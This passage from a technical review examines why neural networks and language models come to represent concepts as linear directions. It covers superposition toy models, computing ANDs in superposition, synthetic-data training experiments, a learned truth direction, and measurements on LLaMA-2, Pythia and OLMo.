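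"Sparse" has a more exact meaning in a related model that Scherlis and colleagues solved in 2022. In that model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis here is the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average second power. A feature that is 1 or −1 with a total probability of p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it can share dimensions only if it is active less than a third of the time.

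### The shapes that training finds

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, so they could plot the direction it gave each feature. When the features were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five in a pentagon.

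The networks tend to learn directions that point away from each other because ReLU removes negative interference. Three directions 120 degrees apart have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so a feature that is active alone produces negative readings for the other two. ReLU sets those readings to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

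In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features split into small groups of this kind, with different groups perpendicular to each other. The groups formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (solids with eight corners). The researchers suspect that these exact shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

The arrangement also depended on which features were active together. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room they ended up side by side, and with even less they merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

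### What the toy model takes for granted

The researchers chose a matrix W as the toy model's encoder, so the model has to represent every feature along a direction. The results show that linear codes can hold many more features than dimensions if the features are sparse, but not that training is more likely to produce linear codes than nonlinear ones.

Nonlinear codes even have more capacity than linear ones. Specifying which 40 of a million features are active takes about 640 bits. If each activation can take eight distinguishable values, it holds three bits, so a nonlinear code could in principle store the list in about 215 dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the width at which linear readers with thresholds make no errors on random directions, which is roughly 2,500 dimensions in this case.

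Nonlinear codes don't need sparsity either. For example, a network could store two numbers between 0 and 1 in one activation by rounding the first down to one decimal place and adding a tenth of the second. The numbers 0.37 and 0.82 become 0.3 + 0.082 = 0.382. The first decimal gives the first number to within 0.1, and the remaining digits give the second. But extracting the first decimal requires a function with nine jumps, which takes about 18 ReLU neurons. The code also magnifies noise, since an error of 0.01 in the activation becomes an error of at least 0.1 in the second number.

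Superposition explains only why representing features as directions doesn't limit a model to d features. The reason to expect directions in the first place has to come from how hard features are to read or from noise.

In one small test, Elhage and colleagues made the encoder nonlinear by adding a ReLU after W. The learned biases were positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. Without biases, networks with enough features got a similar effect by averaging over many features. Training thus undid the nonlinearity, but the decoder was still one matrix followed by a ReLU, which can't decode most nonlinear codes. A fairer test would put several layers on both sides of a narrow bottleneck and train on random, uncorrelated data. The researchers proposed this as an open question and suspected that networks would mostly not use nonlinear codes.

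Superposition also doesn't determine which features get a direction. A model could store 100 shapes and 100 colours as 200 features. "Square" would then add the same vector to red and blue objects, and the parallelism would be 1. Or the model could store all 10,000 combinations as separate features. With random directions, the difference between a red square and a red circle would be almost perpendicular to the difference between a blue square and a blue circle. Both versions fit easily in 4,096 dimensions, and the second has less interference because fewer features are active per object. The toy model can't show which version a network would learn, because the researchers supply the list of features. The parallelism of a concept's differences therefore needs another explanation, such as shared weights or constraints from later layers.

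### Computing with superposed features

A useful layer has to compute new features as well as preserve old ones. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features with only 40 hidden neurons. Computing each feature separately would take 200 neurons, two per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron helped compute a single feature when features were often active, but many features when they were very rarely active.

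Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a layer that computes the AND of every pair among m features. It needs about m^(2/3) neurons, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. For a million features there are 500 billion pairs, while m^(2/3) is 10,000. (Shi and colleagues attribute an even smaller width to the paper, of about √m.)

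In the version with a separate input for each feature, every neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 before its ReLU, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. The network can compute "A and B" by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose each subset contains 5 per cent of the features, and three features other than A and B are active. The average is about 1.15 if A and B are both active. If A is active but B is not, the average is about 0.15, because each of these neurons then fires only if its subset also contains at least one of the other three active features.

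These results apply in the limit of very many features, and the logarithmic factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues note that the guarantee for separate inputs involves the eighth power of log m, which is about 25 billion for a million features if the log is base 2.

Li and colleagues give more practical numbers for a simpler task, in which each AND has its own output neuron. The neuron reads along the sum of the two features' directions, so without noise its input is 0, 1 or 2, and a threshold of 1.5 gives the right answer. When 40 of a million features are active, their formulas give a requirement of about 7,200 to 11,200 dimensions, depending on the threshold and on what counts as success. Reading the features themselves takes 2,500. Many pairs share each feature, so one unusually noisy feature produces many errors at once. This can keep the average number of errors high even when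 most inputs produce none, so bringing the average close to zero takes more dimensions than making most inputs error-free.

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but Shi and colleagues recount an argument from Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that the number a network can compute grows much more slowly. Suppose one architecture must be able to output the same N ANDs in any order, with its weights determining the order. There are N! orders, so the weights need at least log₂(N!) bits, which is about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. For comparison, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, a network of width d can therefore compute at most about d²/log d such features.

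Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active. Hänni and colleagues' layer can be narrower because it always computes the same ANDs. They also show that a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 if extra layers clean up the accumulated errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the near-quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's networks to thresholding after every stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact outputs alone can't explain the gap, because the two papers also set different tasks.

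### Whether training finds such computations

These constructions show which weights would work, but not whether gradient descent finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. It beat a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the advantage depended on the network's design, which had mixed the features together in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

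Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the unmixed task in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so it favours spreading the error across all the features. For example, an error of 1 on half the features and 0 on the rest gives a lower average loss than an error of 0.8 on all of them under squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but a higher one under the fourth power (0.5 against 0.41).

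In the network with the fourth-power loss, each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. A copy that kept these sets but calculated all the weights from a formula with three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while a network that dropped half the features had 28 times the loss. This is good evidence that training can find a superposed computation, though its outputs were about a fifth too small. Language models train on cross-entropy, so results from either loss don't directly show what to expect from them.

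Finding a computed feature with a probe isn't enough to show that a model computes in superposition. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND linearly readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider.

### Predictions about interference and sparsity

Much of the evidence for superposition has other explanations. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features also appear when a network stores perpendicular features along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise from random starting weights even when every feature could have its own dimension. Nearly perpendicular concept directions are also weak evidence, because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually nearly perpendicular.

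Interference predicts, more specifically, that an attacker should be able to change the reading along one direction by making small changes to many features whose overlaps with it all have the same sign. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small classifiers in 2026. According to Shi and colleagues, the most effective attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

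The results for larger networks conflict. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in image networks that were harder to attack, but Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features per neuron can rise as networks become more robust. Both teams had to estimate the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few learned directions at a time. These estimates are uncertain, because autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well on several standard evaluations as fully trained ones.

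A prediction about model size has more support. The squared cosine between random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so if interference causes the loss, doubling the width should halve it. In 2025, Liu and colleagues fitted a power law relating loss to width in open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They treated each token as a feature and examined only the unembeddings, so we can't tell from this result whether interference limits the middle layers. In their toy model, the exponent changes if some features occur much more often than others.

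Prieto and colleagues found in 2026 that overlap between correlated features can help, because each feature provides evidence for the other. Under tight bottlenecks or a penalty on large weights, their networks grouped correlated features into clusters and rings instead of making them perpendicular. The earlier prediction that features which often occur together should not overlap is therefore too simple.

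Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their neurons for each input and can therefore have more specialised ones. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. In 2026, Kong and colleagues took a similar approach by splitting neurons into smaller ones without adding nonzero weights. Fewer neurons then responded to several features, and accuracy on logical tasks improved, most of all where each neuron had previously responded to many features.

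## Training experiments on data with known concepts

The toy model of superposition gives every feature a direction by design, but in other experiments training determines how the network represents concepts. Researchers generate the data from concepts they have chosen, so they know the value of every concept in every example, which nobody knows for ordinary text. They can also change one factor at a time, such as the optimiser, the number of tasks or the nonlinear function, and measure the effect on a concept's direction.

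### Random concepts in lookup tables

Jiang and colleagues simulated the model of text from their theorems, in which each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts. They generated a random graph of three to seven concepts, with an arrow wherever one concept influences another. They gave each concept a random probability of being "yes", between 0.3 and 0.7, for each setting of the concepts that influence it. They then sampled combinations and hid a random selection of the concepts in each. Finally, they trained a model to predict the full combination (the next token) from the partly hidden one (the context).

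The model was the same pair of lookup tables as in the theorems, with as many dimensions as concepts. Training minimised cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. The table gives the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept. The last column compares embedding differences with unembedding differences.

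| Training | Concepts | Unembeddings | Embeddings | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Complete data | 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Complete data, Adam | 3 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Complete data, Adam | 7 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| Few kinds of context | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| Some combinations missing | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
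| Some combinations missing | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The lookup tables make the result more convincing because they give the model no information that "male, royal" and "female, royal" are similar inputs, so the parallel differences can't come from the inputs.

The concepts in these graphs generally depend on one another, so the data don't satisfy the matching condition on log-odds in Theorem 3. Linear structure still appeared, so it doesn't require independent concepts. Adam produced nearly the same structure, so plain gradient descent isn't necessary either.

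This is consistent with Lemma 8. Under the lemma, differences are parallel only if the model's log-odds are proportional, and those can differ from the log-odds in the data. Suppose the differences for gender are exactly parallel, and those for royalty are exactly parallel in another direction. Then "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are the corners of a parallelogram, and king − queen equals man − woman. The model must therefore give "king" versus "queen" the same log-odds as "man" versus "woman" in every context, so gender and royalty are independent in the model even if most royals in the data are men.

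In these simulations, if all probabilities lie between 0.3 and 0.7, ignoring one concept's influence on another raises the cross-entropy by about 0.013 on average and 0.08 at most, from about 0.67 for the influenced concept. Giving "queen" a 10 per cent chance after a context that rules it out raises the cross-entropy more, by about 0.11. Separating the values of each concept therefore lowers the cross-entropy much more than learning how concepts depend on each other. Text with stronger dependencies could give a different result.

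The number of dimensions may also have contributed to the near-perfect parallelism. In the limit that Zhao and colleagues derived, two concepts have a parallelism of only 0.27 when the vectors have a third dimension for the interaction. Jiang and colleagues found that using fewer dimensions than concepts lowered the cosines only slightly, but they report no runs with more dimensions than concepts. Such runs would show whether the parallelism comes from gradient descent or from a lack of spare dimensions.

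The effect of incomplete data depended on what was missing. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to hide. Training on at most 50 of these choices left the unembedding differences almost perfectly parallel, and the result for 100 was similar. Leaving out combinations of concepts weakened the linear structure more, especially in the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger problem may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations add zero probabilities that misalign the vectors. This version is the closest to English, where most combinations of concepts have no word, and it produced the least linear structure.

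### More tasks

The theorem by Wang, Johnston and Fusi assumes that the network's labels are the concepts themselves. An earlier experiment by Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, didn't need this assumption. It started with five hidden numbers and scrambled them with a separate network, which had been trained to spread them over as many dimensions as possible without losing information. Only about 4 per cent of that network's units were active for any given input, and its output filled roughly 190 dimensions. A linear classifier fitted to this output on one half of the range of the hidden numbers worked well on that half but much worse on the other.

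A second network received the scrambled inputs and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the five-dimensional space with a flat boundary at a random angle, so a typical task depended on all five hidden numbers. With one task, the representation in the layer just before the output collapsed onto a line. With two tasks, it was mostly a flat plane, on which two weighted sums of the hidden numbers varied linearly. With ten tasks, it came close to a linear copy of the whole space. Johnston and Fusi report fully "abstract" representations once there were at least as many tasks as hidden numbers, the same threshold as in the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues.

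The inputs were the same throughout, so the extra tasks must have caused the change. Linear structure also appeared when most of the tasks had little to do with the hidden numbers. This matters for language because most choices between words have nothing to do with any one concept, such as gender.

Each task depended on more than one hidden number, yet a linear readout could recover every number individually, and any weighted sum of them equally well. If one number stood for size and another for brightness, the network would have a direction for size, but also one for size plus half the brightness. The number of tasks can explain why a network represents the whole space linearly, but not why the concepts people have names for should stand out in it.

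Johnston and Fusi tested for abstraction by fitting a readout on one half of the space and testing it on the other. They used both a classifier and a regression. The regression is the stricter test because it has to predict the number and not just its sign. Success on the other half is better evidence than ordinary probe accuracy, but "abstract" here doesn't mean that parallelism is 1, because a classifier can transfer well even when parallelism is moderate, as with the earlier shape probe.

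### Tanh and ReLU

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) measured parallelism directly and found that it depends on the network's nonlinear function. The simplest task has four clusters of inputs at random positions. A network with one hidden layer learns to give one label to two of the clusters and a second label to the other two. Differences between randomly placed clusters are nearly perpendicular, so the label's parallelism starts near zero.

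Over 20 simulated networks, those with tanh reached high parallelism, while those with ReLU kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. Both kinds learned the label well. During training, other groupings of the clusters became harder for a linear classifier to decode in the tanh networks and easier in the ReLU networks.

This happens because, in gradient descent, each input x changes a neuron's weights w by an amount proportional to the slope of the nonlinear function at w·x. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have the same label, and that initially w·x₁ = 2 and w·x₂ = −0.2.

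| Function | Slope at 2 | Slope at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |

With tanh, x₂ changes the neuron's weights about 14 times as strongly as x₁ does, so the neuron's response to x₂ catches up with its response to x₁, and it ends up responding to the label. With ReLU, only x₁ changes the weights, so the neuron specialises further in the cluster it already responded to more strongly. Specialised neurons preserve differences within a class in the hidden layer, and the concept differences remain less parallel than with tanh.

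Alleman and colleagues then used artificial data to test which property of tanh matters. Tanh flattens out at both ends and is roughly linear around zero, two properties that usually come together. When they capped ReLU at 1, so that it flattened out at both ends but still had a kink at zero, the networks behaved almost exactly like those with tanh. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

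The advantage of tanh has limits. When the two clusters of each class were at opposite corners of a square, so that the label was an XOR of the coordinates, neither tanh nor ReLU gave parallel differences. A slight linear separation between the classes was enough for tanh networks to produce them, while ReLU networks improved gradually as the separation grew. With enough noise in the training inputs, the tanh networks also switched abruptly to preserving the input structure.

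In larger tasks, with 8 or 32 clusters, parallelism also depended on the number of labels. As the inputs became more similar to the targets, parallelism rose if there were few labels but fell if there were many, because the targets then had little parallel structure themselves. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' theory, in which an interaction in the targets lowers the final parallelism. Alleman and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on photographs, with ten categories merged into five labels. Tanh again made the differences more parallel, though the size of the effect varied.

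These results are hard to explain by considering only the output. Both kinds of network had the same data, the same loss and a linear readout, and both learned the task, but concept differences were more parallel in one kind than in the other. Most transformers use relatives of ReLU in their MLPs, so one might expect neurons there to keep more of the structure of their inputs. It is less clear what to expect in the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of many layers.

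### A direction for truth

Truth is one concept the log-odds theorems don't cover. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason for a model to represent it anyway. True statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so a model that detects a false claim can better predict the next claim.

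Their evidence from real text is weak. In a set of 2,913 news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks an event that the article says did not happen, such as a cancelled meeting, so the article itself may be accurate.

In the main experiment, each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in 99 per cent of examples and random in the rest. A model that has memorized the facts but doesn't use whether the first attribute is correct should always give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99. Using that information lowers the model's average cross-entropy on the second attribute by about 0.056. The reduction would be 0.69 if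 half of the examples were random.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer, one head and no MLP on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even after a false first statement. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. The separation appeared abruptly, at about the time the model became less confident after false statements. When 99.9 per cent of the examples were true, the truth direction took longer to appear, and when all of them were true it didn't appear.

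The direction comes from normalisation, which turns a difference in vector length into a linearly separable one without extra neurons. Attention roughly averages the first subject and its attribute, and training makes these nearly cancel when the attribute is correct. Suppose every example also has a fixed component of 1. A true statement is then at (1, 0, 0), and false ones are at points such as (1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). No linear probe can separate them, because the true statement lies midway between two false ones. Rescaling every vector to length 1 leaves the true statement at (1, 0, 0) but reduces the first coordinate of the false ones to 0.45, so a threshold of 0.7 on that coordinate separates them.

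The same rescaling makes the model more confident after true statements. The vectors for true statements are shorter, so normalisation enlarges what remains of them, including the score of the correct second attribute. In the simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse mathematically, truth can be read along the vector that marks the token's position, which the unembedding doesn't use. A probe can therefore find a truth direction that no later part of the model reads, which the linear-reader argument doesn't predict.

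The probe's success also does not imply that the differences between true and false statements are parallel. In the numerical example, the differences between the true statement and the false ones at (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) are (0.55, −0.89, 0) and (0.55, 0, −0.89) after rescaling. Their cosine similarity is 0.28, although the probe makes no errors.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with MLPs on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. They paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. The models again memorised first and developed the truth direction later. Each model was trained on one relation at a time, such as where people work, so the result doesn't show that a single direction would represent truth for every kind of fact.

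The checks on pretrained models give partial support. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely when a factual sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again. So this model uses something like truth in its predictions, but we can't tell from this how it acquired the direction.

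Researchers can follow its formation in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The probe score below is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating true from false contexts.

| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

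The probe improved while the model was still learning facts, not after it had finished. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts to a language model. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the direction in Pythia, where it forms gradually over many layers. The small transformer therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but apparently not how it arose in Pythia.

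### The readout

All the artificial networks in these experiments have a linear readout, a single matrix that turns the last hidden layer into scores. The log-odds, max-margin and linear-reader explanations all rely on that matrix, but none of these experiments shows whether it is necessary for linear structure.

One could test this by training the lookup tables of Jiang and colleagues on the same data with a different rule for the scores. Squared distance would not be different enough. The score would be

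−‖f(x) − g(y)‖² = 2 f(x)·g(y) − ‖f(x)‖² − ‖g(y)‖²,

and ‖f(x)‖² is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the log-odds remain a linear function of the embedding, plus a constant for each pair of tokens. A small nonlinear network that takes f(x) and g(y) and computes the score would be a real change. If concept differences still became parallel, none of the three explanations could account for it, and the cause would have to lie in the data or in some more general property of training.

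## Tests of the explanations on trained language models

In the experiments on artificial data, researchers chose the concepts and changed one cause at a time. With a trained language model, they can usually only take measurements, so a result that matches a theory may still have another cause. Measurements are most useful when the explanations predict a particular size or pattern.

### Alignment of embeddings and unembeddings

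Theorem 5, on gradient descent, predicts that changing a concept in the context moves the embedding in the same direction as the concept's unembedding differences. Jiang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions.

For the embeddings, they used translated books in four language pairs: French–Spanish, French–German, English–French and German–Spanish. They sampled 150 passages, left out those with fewer than 20 or more than 150 tokens, and averaged the differences between the embeddings of each remaining passage and its translation. For the unembeddings, they averaged the differences between paired words for each of 27 concepts, such as gender ("actor" and "actress") and French–Spanish ("année" and "año"). For each language pair, the average embedding difference had a relatively high cosine similarity with the average word difference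 for the same pair, a nearly as high one with those for related language concepts, and a low one with those for unrelated concepts.

The passages differ in more than language. One example matches the German for "I hate drives" with the Spanish for "I don't like going out by car". Averaging removes such mismatches, but also hides how much the individual differences vary. In the Gemma 4 test by Yang and colleagues, individual word differences for a pair of languages had a parallelism of about 0.2, but the averages of two sets of 40 such differences would have a cosine of about 0.91.

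A second test used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The table won't fit through the doorway because it is too wide" and the same sentence with "narrow" in place of "wide". Jiang and colleagues compared the change in the embedding with the difference between the unembeddings of the words that changed.

| Embedding difference against unembedding difference | Average cosine | Highest cosine |
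|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, same Winograd pair | 0.042 | 0.161 |
| LLaMA-2, different Winograd pairs | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| Simulations, same concept | 0.97 to 0.99 | |

The average for the mismatched pairs is about what random directions would give, and the average for the matched pairs is about three times that. Between the Winograd sentences and the 27 concepts, the highest cosines were 0.31 for "woman"/"baby" and gender, 0.31 for "wide"/"narrow" and size, and 0.30 for "short"/"tall" and size. These are the best three of many combinations, and "woman"/"baby" is only a loose match for gender.

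Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between LLaMA-2 and the simulations to the complexity of language, and say that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. They regard even partial alignment as strong support for their theory. But a positive cosine doesn't require any special tendency of gradient descent. By the softmax identity, the inner product of an embedding difference and an unembedding difference is the change in the log-odds. This inner product must be positive in any model that predicts French words after French text and Spanish words after Spanish text.

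Gradient descent could help explain the size of the cosine, which a change of coordinates can alter without affecting the model's predictions. The theory's distinctive prediction is therefore a cosine close to 1, and the Winograd results are far from that.

The Winograd sentences are a hard test. The next token is probably a full stop after both "because it is too wide" and "because it is too narrow", so learning to predict it does little to move the embedding towards either word. The language pairs fit the theorem better, because the language of a passage makes most words of other languages nearly impossible. Measuring the language cosines at several points in training would be more informative, since the theory predicts that they rise.

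### Nearly perpendicular by default

Jiang and colleagues also found that the unembedding differences for different concepts in LLaMA-2 were almost perpendicular, as their theory predicts for unrelated concepts. But random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular too. Lee and colleagues credit this objection to Golechha and Nandi, who raised it in 2024 against related work on Google's Gemma-2B.

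In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reason that making animal words more likely should not change the relative odds of mammal words and bird words. From this they prove that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", provided that both vectors exist. They tested this on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. Before measuring angles, they "whitened" the unembeddings, rescaling the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction.

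The post *The geometry of feelings and nonsense* applied the same method to other categories. "Joy" and "sadness" came out nearly perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories that each contained about a hundred unrelated words had the same geometry as the animal categories. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones and got the same geometry.

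Whitening is much of the reason, since it brings the tokens' vectors closer to perpendicular. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Any three of them can form a category, and any one of those three a subcategory, with each category's vector being the average of its tokens' vectors. Along the directions of the category's three tokens, the category's vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the subcategory's is (1, 0, 0). The difference between them is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the category's vector. The same holds for any nested categories of such tokens, however arbitrary.

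Park and colleagues replied with new controls. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this shift is almost automatic. If a random parent r is perpendicular to the child c and has the same length, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71.

In a more convincing control, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The perpendicular pattern then disappeared with shuffled unembeddings but remained with the real ones. If tokens were all perpendicular to one another, a parent with twice as many words as its child would now have a cosine of about −0.24 with the step from parent to child, so the control can detect categories that are only lists of words. The real categories pass because the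 mammal words left out of the estimate still resemble the animal words included in it. Similarly, held-out words in a category had projections close to 1 on its vector, while random words had projections close to 0.

Training gives related words a shared component. This supports the log-odds explanation in a general way, since animal words occur in similar contexts, but it doesn't test gradient descent's bias. The near-zero cosines between unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are still what chance would produce, although chance is unlikely to produce the positive cosines within a concept.

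### Frequency in the training text

Language models store many facts that they don't appear to encode linearly, and a good explanation should predict which ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether linear encoding depends on how often the facts occur in the training text.

They studied 24 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. After "Miles Davis plays the", a model has an activation s for the subject in a middle layer and an activation o in the last layer, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. Merullo and colleagues approximated all of them by

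o ≈ W s + b,

with a single matrix W and vector b for the whole relation. To find W, they measured how much each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s, averaged the results over eight examples and rescaled the matrix by one number per relation.

They then used the formula to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" to try to make the model answer "guitar". The share of such edits that work is the relation's causality score. A high score means that one linear formula describes the relation well enough to change the model's answers as intended. It doesn't imply parallel differences, since a matrix can move different subjects in different directions.

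To get the counts, they searched roughly two trillion tokens of training text for about 10,000 names and recorded how often each subject and object occurred in the same training sequence. Relations above a certain average count consistently scored over 0.9.

| Model | Average joint occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

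Some relations below the threshold also had high scores. Across relations, the score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59).

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the total, very likely had high scores by then, so the length of training in itself doesn't seem to matter.

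The causality score might simply measure knowledge, because an edit can hardly produce "guitar" if the model doesn't know who plays what. The score and the model's knowledge are closely related, and in the final model they differed by 11 percentage points on average. But when given examples, OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for 84 per cent of stars, while its causality score for that relation was 44 per cent. A star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average. The relation between companies and their products also had a low frequency and showed a similar gap. These two relations are the best evidence that frequency affects how a model encodes a fact and not just whether it learns it.

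Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, inferring frequencies from linearity. They fitted a regression on one model and tested it on the other, using relations excluded from the fitting. The table gives the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Count to predict, and model tested | Guessing the average | From the model's probabilities | From linearity scores |
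|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone, GPT-J | 31 | 42 | 65 |
| Object alone, OLMo | 41 | 41 | 49 |
| Subject with object, GPT-J | 57 | 66 | 76 |
| Subject with object, OLMo | 67 | 60 | 68 |

The scores help most in predicting how often objects occur in GPT-J's training text. Joint counts are more strongly correlated with linearity, but they vary so little that guessing the average already does well. Individual predictions can be far off. For example, Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

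The evidence linking frequency to linearity is only correlational, because nobody changed the models' training data. Relations whose word pairs often occur together tend to involve countries and cities, which also occur with many other words. In word vectors, analogies still worked after researchers deleted the sentences that contained both words of a pair, so joint occurrences may only indicate how well the text covers each name. A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model, one on the full text and one on the same text without the sentences that name both a country and its capital.

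Even a causal effect of frequency would not show which explanation is right, because each of them leads us to expect some effect. Merullo and colleagues connect their result to the matching condition on log-odds. That condition concerns ratios of probabilities, so a rare relation could satisfy it as well as a common one, but the model estimates those ratios less accurately for rare facts. Gradient descent also has fewer examples of rare facts to learn from, and later layers have fewer occasions to use them. None of the explanations predicts a threshold of a thousand.

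### Where in the network

The log-odds and max-margin proofs cover only the last layer, but researchers find the best directions in earlier layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Probes for the location of a place or the date of an event stop improving about halfway through the network. True and false statements also separate most clearly at intermediate layers, and when researchers did find nonlinear representations, they were most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

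These findings don't contradict the log-odds theorems, which concern only distinctions that affect the next token. After "I loved this film. I saw it on", the reviewer's opinion hardly affects the next word, so the final embedding needn't contain it. But the theorems can't explain why the middle layers contain it.

The linear-reader argument does cover those layers. The rise and fall of probe accuracy fits its prediction that a concept needs a direction only while later layers still use it. Steering results are harder to interpret because steering would get weaker near the output even if the concept's direction stayed equally consistent throughout. For example, a vector added three layers before the end has only three layers left to process it.

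The depth law for linear networks fits less well, because it allows parallelism to rise or fall with depth but not to peak in the middle. However, the law leaves out nonlinear functions, and the studies of sentiment and truth mostly report probe accuracy or steering success, which may not track parallelism. The small transformers of Zhao and colleagues are a closer match, because their middle layers could keep an arrangement by shared attributes that the last layer tended to lose.

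If concepts fade because the next token doesn't depend on them, concepts that always affect the next token should remain easy to decode up to the end. This can be tested on the network trained on Othello games, because the legal moves always depend on the board.

### Black and white, mine and yours

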